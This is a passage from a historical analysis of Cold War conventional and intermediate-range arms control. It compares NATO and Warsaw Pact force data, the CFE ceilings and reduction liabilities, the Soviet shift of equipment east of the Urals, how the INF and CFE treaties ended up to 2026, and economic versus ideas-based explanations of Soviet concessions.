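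On 30 January 1989 the Pact published detailed data on both alliances for the first time, as of 1 July 1988. Bulgaria sent the tables to the United Nations with Strezov's letter to the Secretary-General (1989). NATO had released its own estimates two months earlier, which the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* and the same newspaper's *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* report. The two sets of figures differ a good deal:

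| | Pact forces, by the Pact's count | NATO forces, by the Pact's count | Pact forces, by NATO's count | NATO forces, by NATO's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 59,470 | 30,690 | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| Armoured vehicles | 70,330 | 46,900 | 71,000 | 35,351 |
| Artillery and mortars | 71,560 | 57,060 | 43,400 | 14,458 |
| Combat aircraft | 7,876 | 7,130 | 8,250 | 3,977 |
| Helicopters | 2,785 | 5,270 | 3,700 | 2,419 |

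The Pact admitted to more tanks and artillery than NATO had attributed to it, partly because the two sides used different counting rules. The Pact included light tanks, guns of 75 mm or more and mortars of 50 mm or more, while NATO counted only main battle tanks and artillery of 100 mm or more. The Pact's rules also raised its estimate of NATO's forces, because NATO had many of the smaller guns.

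The Pact's ministers still described the overall balance as rough parity. They acknowledged their lead in tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles, but pointed to NATO's lead in attack aircraft (4,075 to 2,783), anti-tank missile launchers (18,070 to 11,465) and large warships (499 to 102). They proposed removing the imbalances on both sides. The British government welcomed the admission about tanks but rejected the claim of parity, according to Hansard (1989).

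By 1989, disagreement over data threatened the talks less than it had in the earlier Vienna negotiations. Shevardnadze said on 18 January that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", and a European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that NATO now cared more about final limits and how to verify them. Under an equal ceiling, an error in the starting figure doesn't change the result if inspectors can count what is left. This hadn't helped in the earlier talks because the ceiling applied to soldiers, who are harder to count than tanks, and the East refused inspections. By 1989 Moscow had dropped its objection to inspections.

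### Equal ceilings for each alliance

The CFE talks opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989 with 23 states. NATO proposed that each alliance keep no more than 20,000 tanks in Europe, with similar limits on artillery and armoured vehicles. The Warsaw Pact accepted the principle of equal ceilings below the level of the side with fewer weapons, and in May it proposed the same tank limit. The two alliances therefore agreed on the principle and the tank limit before the communist governments of eastern Europe fell.

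Setting the limits by alliance let each side divide its allowance among its members. But an alliance ceiling alone would have allowed the Soviet Union to cut its allies' forces and keep nearly all of the Pact's 20,000 tanks for itself. Article VI of the treaty therefore limited what any one state could hold:

| | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
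| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The treaty allows 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, not the 36,000 given in one widely copied fact sheet. The Pact's required cut in these vehicles adds up only with a limit of 30,000.

The limit on any single state applied to everyone, but only the Soviet Union had enough equipment to be constrained by it. By comparison, the United States declared 5,904 tanks in Europe in November 1990. The limit was a compromise, since NATO had first asked for 12,000 tanks per state. It became much more important as the Pact broke up, because it also stopped Moscow from taking over the allowances of departing allies.

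### What NATO gave up

NATO at first wanted to leave out aircraft, helicopters and troops. The Pact wanted to include them, partly because it believed NATO led in attack aircraft and helicopters. At the end of May 1989, President George H. W. Bush agreed to include them. He also proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each limit the troops they stationed in other European countries to 275,000.

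NATO made a procedural concession by agreeing to put aircraft on the agenda, but the final treaty did not require it to cut any. The Pact had 1,829 interceptors that could not attack ground targets, and by its count NATO had only 50. A limit on attack aircraft alone would have forced NATO to make cuts. The final limit covered nearly all land-based combat aircraft, including interceptors, so the Pact had to remove 1,572, while NATO, with 5,939, could add 861.

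The Pact gained equally little on helicopters. The treaty counted only attack helicopters, of which NATO declared 1,736 and the Pact 1,701. Both were below the ceiling of 2,000, so neither had to remove any. The talks did not cover ships. The Pact had argued in January 1989 that NATO's leads in other weapons offset the Pact's lead in tanks, but the treaty required deep cuts only in the weapons where the Pact was ahead.

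In early 1990 the two superpowers agreed on lower troop limits than Bush had proposed, but the negotiators dropped them before the treaty was signed. Soviet forces were by then due to leave eastern Europe, so Moscow had less reason to accept a limit on its own troops. In August 1990, however, West Germany promised the conference that a united Germany would limit its armed forces to 370,000 men. This addressed Moscow's old worry about the Bundeswehr, though the promise was part of the settlement on unification and not made in exchange for cuts in Soviet tanks.

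The treaty had very little effect on American forces. The Congressional Budget Office memorandum printed with Woolsey's speech gives the American share of the cuts as 1,898 tanks, 375 armoured vehicles and 109 artillery pieces. The United States could meet its share without disbanding any units, by taking the equipment from reserve stocks in Europe and either destroying it or giving it to an ally.

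### Working through the November 1990 table

On the eve of the signing, the 22 remaining states exchanged data on their equipment. FAS gives the totals and the resulting reduction liabilities:

| | Pact holdings | Pact must cut | NATO holdings | NATO must cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 33,191 | 13,191 | 25,091 | 5,949 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 42,949 | 12,949 | 34,453 | 4,631 |
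| Artillery | 26,953 | 6,953 | 20,620 | 2,334 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,939 | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,701 | 0 | 1,736 | 0 |
| *Total* | | *34,665* | | *12,914* |

The Pact's cuts are its holdings minus the treaty's ceilings. The same subtraction for NATO gives 10,164 items, but its cuts are 2,750 larger because its members had divided up their allowance in a way that left them somewhat below the ceilings.

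NATO's holdings also included about 2,300 tanks, 6,500 armoured vehicles, 2,200 artillery pieces and 400 aircraft inherited from East Germany. Without them, by the Congressional Budget Office's count, NATO would have had to cut 3,615 tanks and 118 artillery pieces, a total of 3,733. German unification accounted for the other 9,181 items, or 71 percent of NATO's required cuts.

If East Germany had stayed in the Pact and its equipment had counted on the Pact's side, the same ceilings would have required the Pact to cut about 46,000 items and NATO to cut 3,733. The ratio would have been more than 12 to 1, instead of the 2.7 to 1 in the official totals. Unification made the treaty look considerably more balanced than the bargain the two alliances had negotiated.

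### Starting from 1988 instead

The 1990 table also leaves out what the Pact had already removed. For tanks, the three available baselines give very different pictures:

| Starting figures | Pact cut needed to reach 20,000 tanks | NATO cut needed to reach 20,000 tanks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pact's data, July 1988 | 39,470 | 10,690 |
| NATO's estimate, November 1988 | 31,500 | None, with room for 3,576 more |
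| Treaty declarations, November 1990 | 13,191 | 5,091 |

Moving the baseline back to 1988 makes the Pact's required cut between two and three times as large. The difference between the two sides' cuts rises from about 8,100 tanks to 28,780 by the Pact's figures, or 31,500 by NATO's.

Neither of the 1988 sources is fully reliable. In 1990 NATO declared about 22,800 tanks, excluding East German ones. That was some 6,400 more than it had published in 1988, although it had hardly built up its forces since. The Pact had complained that NATO's data were selective, and it seems to have been right about tanks. But the Pact's own figure for NATO was about 7,900 higher than the declared total, partly because it included light tanks. If NATO had about 22,800 tanks in 1988, it would have needed to cut only about 2,800 to reach the ceiling.

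Comparisons for artillery are less useful because the Pact's 1988 figures include small mortars and guns that the treaty did not count. This difference in definition accounts for much of the apparent drop from 71,560 to 26,953.

### How much was still Moscow's to give

By November 1990 the Pact was an alliance mostly in name. Moscow had agreed to withdraw its troops from Hungary and Czechoslovakia by mid-1991 and from Germany by the end of 1994. The Pact ceased to be a military alliance on 1 April 1991. So some of the 34,665 items were no longer the Soviet Union's to concede.

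FAS gives the Soviet liability separately, and the Federation of American Scientists also publishes each state's declared holdings. Subtracting the Soviet figures from the Pact's shows how the cuts were divided:

| | Soviet cut | Share of Soviet holdings | Allies' cut | Share of allies' holdings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 7,575 | 37 percent | 5,616 | 45 percent |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 9,890 | 34 percent | 3,059 | 22 percent |
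| Artillery | 763 | 6 percent | 6,190 | 47 percent |
| Combat aircraft | 1,461 | 23 percent | 111 | 6 percent |
| *Total* | *19,689* | | *14,976* | |

The Soviet Union therefore had to make 57 percent of the Pact's cuts, and its five remaining allies would make the other 43 percent. Moscow could no longer dictate how the allies made theirs. CIA's *Warsaw Pact Arms Control Policymaking* had already found that, without Soviet orders, the members would have to reach a consensus on how to divide the reductions. The allies also wanted a share of the savings and resented the prospect of Moscow keeping them all. The Soviet Union alone still had to cut more than five times as many items as NATO did, when the East German equipment is excluded from NATO's total.

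The withdrawal from eastern Europe did not produce these cuts by itself, because a tank moved from East Germany to Ukraine or Belorussia was still west of the Urals and still counted under the treaty. Without the treaty, Soviet troops would still have gone home, but the Soviet Union could have kept their equipment in its western districts.

The Congressional Budget Office's scores for ground forces in central Europe give a rough idea of how much this was worth. They assume that both sides have brought in their reinforcements:

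| Situation | Eastern strength for each unit of NATO strength |
| --- | --- |
| Whole Pact, 1988 | 1.5 |
| Whole Pact, after the unilateral cuts | 1.2 |
| Soviet Union alone, before the CFE cuts | About 1 |
| Soviet Union alone, after the CFE cuts | 0.6 |

By this measure, the unilateral cuts removed more than half of the Pact's lead. The loss of its allies then left the Soviet Union about level with NATO, and the treaty put it well behind. These scores probably overstate Soviet strength in the last two rows, because Soviet forces would have had to cross countries that might resist them. Judging by these scores, Moscow still had a good deal to give up in 1990, though it no longer had a lead.

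The Pact's collapse left the Soviet Union accepting less than the parity it had offered. When Moscow agreed to equal ceilings in 1989, it could expect the Pact as a whole to match NATO's 20,000 tanks. A year later it had only its own allowance, which the treaty capped at two thirds of NATO's. It could have demanded new terms, but its position was weak. Refusing to sign would not have restored its allies or bases, and it would have faced a united Germany and 15 other NATO members with no limit on their equipment. The decision to sign is therefore easier to understand than the earlier decision to accept equal ceilings, which came before the collapse and cannot be explained by it.

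Almost three quarters of the recorded fall in Soviet tank numbers west of the Urals came before the treaty was signed, through the unilateral cuts and the transfer of thousands of tanks beyond the Urals. The Pact's data listed 41,580 Soviet tanks west of the Urals in July 1988. Moscow declared 20,694 in November 1990, and the treaty would require it to cut that to about 13,100. A change in counting rules explains some of the difference between the 1988 and 1990 figures.

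## How the larger cuts were evaded, and how both treaties ended

Before the Soviet Union signed the CFE Treaty, its army moved much of its surplus equipment east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. FAS reports that it moved more than 57,000 items, nearly three times the 19,689 that the treaty then required the Soviet Union to destroy.

Equal ceilings encourage parties to move tanks out of the area of application before the count, because each tank moved is one fewer to destroy. The party with more tanks has the most to gain, and the Soviet Union had plenty of room for them on its own territory just outside the area.

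### The count of November 1990

In the data exchanged in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the Soviet Union declared about half as many tanks as it had reported for July 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. They thought the missing equipment included 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, 12,000 armoured vehicles, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 aircraft.

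Soviet diplomats replied that since 1989 the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to units in Asia or depots beyond the Urals. That accounted for about 12,000 of the nearly 20,900 tanks that had disappeared from the Soviet figures. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* (1990), written by a critic of the treaty a few days before the signing, puts the number moved east at 15,000 or more. Adding the 4,000 gives about 19,000, and the change in counting rules could explain the rest. Most of the missing tanks had therefore probably left the area rather than been hidden inside it.

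The American estimates may have been too high because they were out of date. According to the Heritage Foundation, most of the equipment moved within weeks, so earlier intelligence would have counted tanks that had since left. A dispute over which units the treaty covered explains another part of the difference between the American and Soviet figures. The Soviet data also omitted 18 light armoured vehicles belonging to the civil defence forces, and Moscow never explained why.

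The transfers were lawful, because no state had yet signed the treaty, and they were not secret. General Mikhail Moiseyev, Akhromeyev's successor as chief of the General Staff, had described many of them at a Pentagon press conference in early October, and Shevardnadze sent Baker a detailed letter on 13 October. But Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet ambassador to the talks, had told other delegates that month to expect about 1,600 units and sites open to inspection. Moscow declared fewer than 1,000, because units that had lost their equipment no longer counted.

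Soviet diplomats said the equipment was moved to avoid the cost of destroying it and to defend the border with China. The Heritage Foundation replied that Moscow was still building about 3,400 tanks a year and already had 11,500 facing China's 7,500. This reply is stronger on China than on cost, because a government can find money for new tanks and still want to avoid paying to scrap old ones. After losing the argument over the SS-23, Soviet commanders probably also wanted to save what they could before the diplomats signed.

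### Army units moved to the navy

The General Staff also transferred equipment on paper without moving it out of the area. It assigned three army divisions to the naval infantry, created a new coastal defence force, and gave armoured vehicles to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's long-range nuclear missiles.

| New owner | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
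| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,791 | 0 |
| *Total* | *933* | *3,516* | *1,080* |

These add up to 5,529 items, although another chapter from the Federation of American Scientists gives 6,289. Moscow argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces and that the rocket forces' vehicles were for internal security. The NATO states answered that the treaty limited all equipment of the listed types inside the area, whoever held it.

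NATO had the better argument, because negotiators on both sides had treated this equipment as covered until the data exchange, and the Soviet reading would have let a state exempt any division by putting it under naval command. The United States and many other signatories suspended ratification until Moscow agreed to account for the equipment.

### The settlement of June 1991

On 14 June 1991, after months of negotiation, the Soviet Union made two pledges. The first, which was legally binding, covered the reassigned units. Moscow could keep equipment in its naval units up to a fixed limit, but it had to destroy an equal amount from its forces as a whole. This added 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 972 armoured vehicles to the total it had to destroy.

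The tank and artillery figures match the totals given to the naval infantry and coastal defence combined. The figure for armoured vehicles matches coastal defence alone, so there seems to have been no equivalent cut for the naval infantry's 753. The rocket forces also kept their vehicles without a matching reduction.

In the second pledge, which was only politically binding, Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the items it had moved beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. These were 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles. Putting the two pledges together with the original liability gives a rough measure of what the transfers saved:

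| | Items to destroy or convert |
| --- | --- |
| Soviet liability at signature | 19,689 |
| Pledge on naval units | 2,985 |
| Pledge on equipment east of the Urals | 14,500 |
| *Total after June 1991* | *37,174* |
| Total if the 57,000 items had stayed west of the Urals | about 79,700 |

The last figure is close to the 80,000 items that the Heritage Foundation said NATO had expected Moscow to destroy. It is probably an upper limit, since Moscow could have exported some of the equipment. Even so, the settlement required the Soviet Union to cut less than half of what it would have had to cut without the transfers. It did best on armoured vehicles. The Heritage Foundation's early estimate was that it had moved 25,000 of them, but it promised to cut only 1,500.

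Monitoring was also weaker in the east. Inside the treaty area, NATO inspectors could watch any reduction, and Moscow had no right to refuse them. Beyond the Urals, NATO could monitor reductions only by satellite, although Moscow promised to leave the destroyed equipment visible from above. Half of the naval reductions were also to take place beyond the Urals, bringing the total there to 15,993 pieces of equipment, or 43 percent of everything Moscow now had to cut.

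Russia inherited the eastern pledge and was slow to carry it out. Six weeks before the 1995 deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the other signatories that Russia could not afford to finish on time, and that the equipment was no threat because weather and neglect had ruined it. The Heritage Foundation paper had conceded in 1990 that this might happen. In May 1996 the other states accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to provide documents, display weathered tanks with their hatches and engine covers open, and let foreign experts examine them before they were scrapped.

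### Dividing the Soviet share

After the Soviet Union collapsed, eight of its successor states had to divide its equipment and liabilities. They agreed on national limits in Tashkent on 15 May 1992, but the liabilities they declared that December were 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured vehicles short of the Soviet total. Wars in the Caucasus and Moldova were a major cause. Armed groups outside government control held some of the equipment, and departing Russian troops had left wrecks that nobody would claim. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted credit for equipment lost in battle, which the treaty did not allow. By November 1994 the shortfall had fallen to 539 tanks but risen to 1,394 armoured vehicles.

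The flank limits caused a longer dispute. They capped equipment in the northern and southern parts of the treaty area, including Norway, parts of Turkey and four Soviet military districts. Each group of states could have 4,700 tanks, 6,000 artillery pieces and 5,900 armoured vehicles there. Gorbachev accepted these limits in the last stage of the talks, when nobody expected the Soviet Union to break up so soon. Russia inherited two of the four districts, around Leningrad and in the North Caucasus, and could keep only 580 armoured vehicles in active units across both.

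In June 1993 the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded a change to the CFE treaty's flank limits. His general staff wanted to exempt 400 tanks, 820 artillery pieces and 2,420 armoured vehicles so that it could field another mechanised division. The limits were the same for both groups of states, but only Russia and Ukraine were restricted in where they could put forces within their own borders. A 1996 agreement removed several Russian districts and one Ukrainian district from the flank zone, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022).

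In 1999 the signatories agreed on an adapted treaty to replace the limits on two alliances, one of which no longer existed. Russia gained more room for equipment in the Caucasus and promised to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members said they would ratify the new treaty once Russia had kept that promise. Russia said it had done enough and the delay was unjustified. It also objected that the Baltic states, which had joined NATO in 2004, were outside the treaty, and that inspections were too intrusive. It suspended its participation in December 2007 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, during its war against Ukraine. In response, NATO members suspended the treaty.

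### How the INF Treaty ended

Russian officials were questioning the INF Treaty before the United States accused them of breaking it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of articles and podcasts, reports had emerged by March 2005 that the Russian defence minister had sounded out his American counterpart about a possible withdrawal. In February 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that countries such as Iran, Pakistan and North Korea could have the missiles the treaty banned, while Russia and the United States could not.

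The United States raised the alleged violation with Russia in 2013 and made it public in 2014. It later named the missile, a ground-launched cruise missile, as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the American case, which rested on two sets of tests. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Neither set alone showed a violation, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

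Russia said the 9M729 had never flown as far as 480 km. It did not acknowledge the missile's existence until Washington published its name in late 2017, which makes the denial less credible, but the United States did not release the evidence needed to settle the question. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and show that it could not fly further. In return, they wanted the United States to show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans replied that looking at a missile would not reveal its range, and demanded that Russia destroy it. Negotiators had avoided this problem with the SS-23 by naming it in the treaty, but they could not do that for a missile designed years later. The right to on-site inspections had also expired in 2001.

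The second American complaint was about China, which had never joined the treaty. Cuomo, in *It's Time to Make a New Deal*, argued that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have been illegal if China had joined. By his count, China had about 2,000 conventionally armed missiles threatening American bases and ships in the western Pacific. The treaty allowed the United States to respond with missiles on ships and aircraft, but Cuomo thought these far too expensive. He estimated that China could build 1,227 anti-ship missiles for the $13 billion that one American aircraft carrier cost. The treaty had also become a greater disadvantage to the United States as China's economy grew. The American economy was 18 times the size of China's in 1987, but only one and a half times its size when Cuomo wrote.

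When Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he cited Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. China may have mattered more than the formal case against Russia suggests, since Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, had said the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

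### Missiles since 2019

Putin then promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until the United States had deployed them there, as Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports. By the American account, this promise meant little because Russia had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729.

Russia dropped the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry cited American plans to station Typhon and Dark Eagle missile systems in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). That December it released video of the Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile with an estimated range of 5,500 km, on duty in Belarus. Inquisitr's *Russian President Vladimir Putin Deploys Nuclear-Capable Missiles in Belarus Sparking Escalation Fears*, which relays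 a Reuters report, adds that Belarus expected to host ten Oreshnik systems.

Trump then cancelled the deployment to Germany that Russia had cited, after the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, criticised his war with Iran, according to Fair Observer's *Filling the European Capability Hole Left by American Decisions*. Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reported that Germany agreed in July 2026 to buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles and station them on its own soil. The Russian newspaper Kommersant expects delivery by the end of the decade.

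The US military sent a Typhon missile system to Japan for exercises in June 2026 and planned to move it to an American base there from mid-October, according to Arab News' *Russia says the deployment of US Typhon missiles in Japan*. The system can fire Tomahawk missiles up to 1,600 km, according to Japanese reports cited in Xinhua's *Russia warns Japan over U.S. Typhon missile deployment* (2026). Russia protested and threatened countermeasures.

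Neither side had opened talks on a replacement by late 2026. In September Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there was no dialogue with Washington on strategic weapons, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China still refuses to join three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

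### Did the unequal cuts cause the exits?

If unequal cuts cause resentment that later destroys a treaty, we would expect the side that cut more to leave first and to complain mainly about the cuts. We would also expect treaties with more even terms to last longer.

The INF Treaty fits this only in part. By the American account, Russia broke the treaty first, but the United States, which had destroyed 1,000 fewer missiles, formally ended it. Moscow had finished its extra cuts by May 1991, and after that both countries had the same limit of zero. Putin has called the treaty unilateral disarmament by the Soviet Union, explaining that the United States kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. That advantage would have remained even if both sides had destroyed the same number of land-based missiles.

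Both governments also complained that other countries were free to build the banned missiles. Russia worried about states to its south and east, and the United States about China. This problem arose because the treaty had only two parties, and it grew as more countries learned to make accurate missiles cheaply. Splitting the cuts equally in 1987 would not have prevented it.

The CFE Treaty's overall ceilings do not seem to have constrained armies much in later years. Some time before Russia's suspension, NATO reported that all the signatories together had fewer than 25,000 tanks and fewer than 29,000 artillery pieces, against an allowance of 40,000 each. Some had continued to destroy equipment voluntarily after the reduction period ended. These totals don't show how close Russia was to its own limits, but they make it unlikely that Russia left because of the overall ceilings. The flank limits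 did constrain Russia, and its generals resented them. The other signatories loosened these limits in 1996 and offered to loosen them further in 1999, but Russia still left.

NATO enlargement better explains the Russian complaints of 2007, and it made the treaty's terms more unequal than they had been at signature. The ceilings applied to the two original groups of states, so Poland's tanks still counted against the old eastern limit after Poland joined NATO. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation rejects Russia's argument that enlargement could take NATO over its limit, because NATO itself had no limit. The Center is right about the law, but the same rule supports Russia's underlying complaint. By 2004 all five of Moscow's remaining allies from 1990, with about 6,900 tanks of the eastern allowance, had joined NATO. NATO members could then lawfully have had up to about 26,900 tanks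 in the area, while Russia had to share an allowance of about 13,100 with the other Soviet successor states.

New START, signed in 2010, set the same limits on American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, but it did not last longer than the INF and CFE treaties. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, as TASS's *After New START expiration, Russia needs more Oreshnik missile systems* recounts. It had been in force for 15 years, although it always had an expiry date. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, and Russia took part in the CFE Treaty for about 15 before suspending it. Three treaties are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that worsening relations between Russia and the West did more damage than how the cuts were divided.

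The 1990 evasion supports the resentment claim better than either exit does. It came before NATO enlarged into eastern Europe and before China's missiles mattered to the treaty, and it directly reduced what the army had to destroy.

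## Economic strain and new thinking as explanations

Most scholars accept that the Soviet economy was in trouble in the 1980s and that Gorbachev's circle had new ideas about security, but they disagree about which mattered more. Deudney and Ikenberry (2011), in *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, found no overall consensus among the specialists whose articles they collected. They thought a consensus was unlikely, partly because the explanations rest on competing theories of politics.

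That debate is mostly about why Moscow retreated from the Cold War at all. The two treaties raise the narrower question of why it agreed to cut more than its rival. A country can reduce its military spending without agreeing to that.

### The economic case

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) makes a detailed case for the economic strain explanation. Soviet economic growth slowed steadily from 1960 and then sharply from the mid-1970s, with the rate halving between 1975 and 1980. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. At that rate, the Soviet economy would fall from 57 percent of the size of the American economy, its peak by the CIA's estimate, to about 52 percent in a decade. The Soviet Union had expected to catch up, and most other large economies belonged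 to American allies.

In the early 1980s the armed forces took about 40 percent of the state budget and 15 to 20 percent of GDP, several times the American share. Foreign aid took about 2 percent of GDP. Subsidised energy for eastern Europe cost more each year because the Soviet Union had used up its most accessible deposits. Gorbachev later wrote that 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles spent on science went to military research. Even so, the country made only 51,000 personal computers in 1987, compared with nearly 8.7 million in the United States. Soviet officers expected the next American weapons to depend on microelectronics.

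Brooks and Wohlforth add a cause that earlier accounts had neglected, the economic harm of being isolated from global production. From the late 1970s, Western companies increasingly developed technology together and spread their factories across several countries. According to a study they cite, firms in information technology and biotechnology formed 6.5 new alliances a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Such alliances were most common in industries with military uses, such as computers and aerospace, and the Soviet Union took no part in them. To join in, it had to persuade Western governments to relax their trade controls, which meant changing its foreign policy.

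This gives Moscow an economic reason to sign a treaty that saves little on weapons. According to Shultz's memoirs, Akhromeyev gave this reason at the Washington summit in December 1987, telling him that the Soviet Union was in trouble and could not stay isolated, and that this was "why we made such a lopsided deal on INF". But he was talking to the US secretary of state, about a week after his own officers had stopped resisting the loss of the SS-23, so he may have been trying to present a decision he disliked in a favorable way.

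Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the new ideas were largely "endogenous" to material decline, meaning that the ideas had their effect mainly because decline had made the old policy too expensive. They count only economic costs, so they leave out military gains such as the removal of the Pershing II.

They compare the Soviet Union with Britain before the First World War, whose growth lagged Germany's by a similar margin. Britain responded by reducing its commitments and seeking better relations with its rivals, including Germany, but it also kept building battleships to stay ahead of the German navy. A declining power can therefore cut back its commitments and still keep its lead in the weapon it values most.

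### How far to trust the figures

Nobody had reliable figures for the Soviet economy. Official statistics vastly overstated output. The CIA reworked them, but critics, including some at the agency, thought its estimates were still too high. The Russian economist G. I. Khanin produced lower estimates that many economists found more realistic, though they disagreed about his method.

All three sets of figures show growth slowing for 25 years, and the official set shows the steepest slowdown. Soviet leaders who believed the official figures had an inflated idea of how much the country produced, but they had no reason to be complacent about the trend.

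Estimates of the military burden in the 1980s also differ:

| Who made the estimate | Military share of the economy |
| --- | --- |
| CIA, for 1980 | 15 percent of national product |
| Clifford Gaddy, an American economist, from the size of the defence workforce | 20 percent of GDP |
| Gorbachev | 20 percent of output |
| Ligachev | 18 percent of national income |
| Oleg Baklanov, party secretary for the defence industry | Under 12 percent of output, and later perhaps 15 |

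These shares don't all measure the same thing. The Soviet definition of national income left out most services, so 18 percent of it was less than 18 percent of GDP. The politicians also had reasons to favor their own figures, since Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and Baklanov wanted to protect it. But even Baklanov's lower figure would be very high for a country at peace.

It is therefore fairly certain that the burden was heavy. But it had been heavy for a long time, so its size alone can't explain a change in policy. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that it was rising in the early and mid-1980s. Gorbachev contributed to the rise by reversing Brezhnev's cap on military spending and putting an increase into the plan for 1986 to 1990.

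### The case for ideas

In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English (2002) objected that Brooks and Wohlforth had given too much weight to material causes and too little to the new thinkers around Gorbachev. He agreed that the Soviet reforms would not have begun without economic decline, but argued that decline allowed several responses and that most of the old leadership would have been content to muddle through indefinitely.

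English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* presents Gorbachev's foreign policy as the result of an intellectual revolution among a generation of Soviet reformers. Many of them worked in research institutes founded in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *Rethinking New Thinking*, a review of the book in the magazine *America*. The people and many of their ideas were therefore in place well before the economic crisis. Arbatov, who recommended a cut of 500,000 troops six months before Gorbachev announced it, ran one of these institutes, and Yakovlev, who argued for untying the package, had run another.

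Other political scientists have studied how such ideas reached the leadership. Jeffrey Checkel looked at experts within Soviet institutions, who could offer leaders a new policy once a crisis had discredited the old one. Matthew Evangelista and Thomas Risse-Kappen gave more weight to contacts across borders, such as those between Soviet and Western scientists and arms control specialists. Because the Soviet system was centralised, these outsiders could change policy by persuading a few people at the top.

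Several arms control decisions show traces of this. An official from the space industry had urged Gorbachev to build a Soviet version of SDI, but Soviet scientists concluded that countering even a finished SDI would cost much less. Sagdeev later said this had saved the country "a few billion rubles". In West Germany, a network of researchers founded in 1980 had been working out how to organise an army that could defend territory but not seize it, and some of their ideas reached Gorbachev through his advisers. His promise in December 1988 to withdraw river-crossing and assault-landing units resembles this approach. A government that only wanted to save money would have had no particular reason to start with those units.

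Some of the foreign visitors who influenced Gorbachev were not new thinkers. Kissinger's group mainly told the Soviet side what Washington would not accept, and Thatcher explained why western Europeans feared the Soviet army. Gorbachev could use this information without changing his basic worldview.

Soviet insiders also disagree about how much ideas mattered. Holloway notes that Chernyaev gives new thinking a central role. Chernyaev was present for many of the decisions, but he was committed to new thinking himself, so his account probably favours that explanation. His commitment also makes him a poor judge of how generals and industrial ministers received the same arguments.

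Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) conceded in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, their reply to English, that they had failed to separate the question of where the ideas came from and the question of why they became policy. They claimed to answer only the second, and could quote English's own statement that stressing economic necessity was Gorbachev's best way to win over men like Ligachev. They also pointed out that Yakovlev's institute had studied how far the Soviet economy lagged behind the West's, so some of the new thinking was a response to decline.

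### Whether Moscow had an alternative

Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, lists three possible responses to decline: lashing out, holding on to what one has, or appeasing the rival and retrenching. He thinks the first two had poor odds of success for a country clearly weaker than its nuclear-armed rival, but he admits that another leader might have acted differently. Brooks and Wohlforth later clarified that they were claiming retrenchment was the most likely response, not the only possible one.

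English's main example of an alternative comes from an interview with General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff. Gareev said that he and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, had wanted to abandon Soviet clients in the third world, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching every American weapon.

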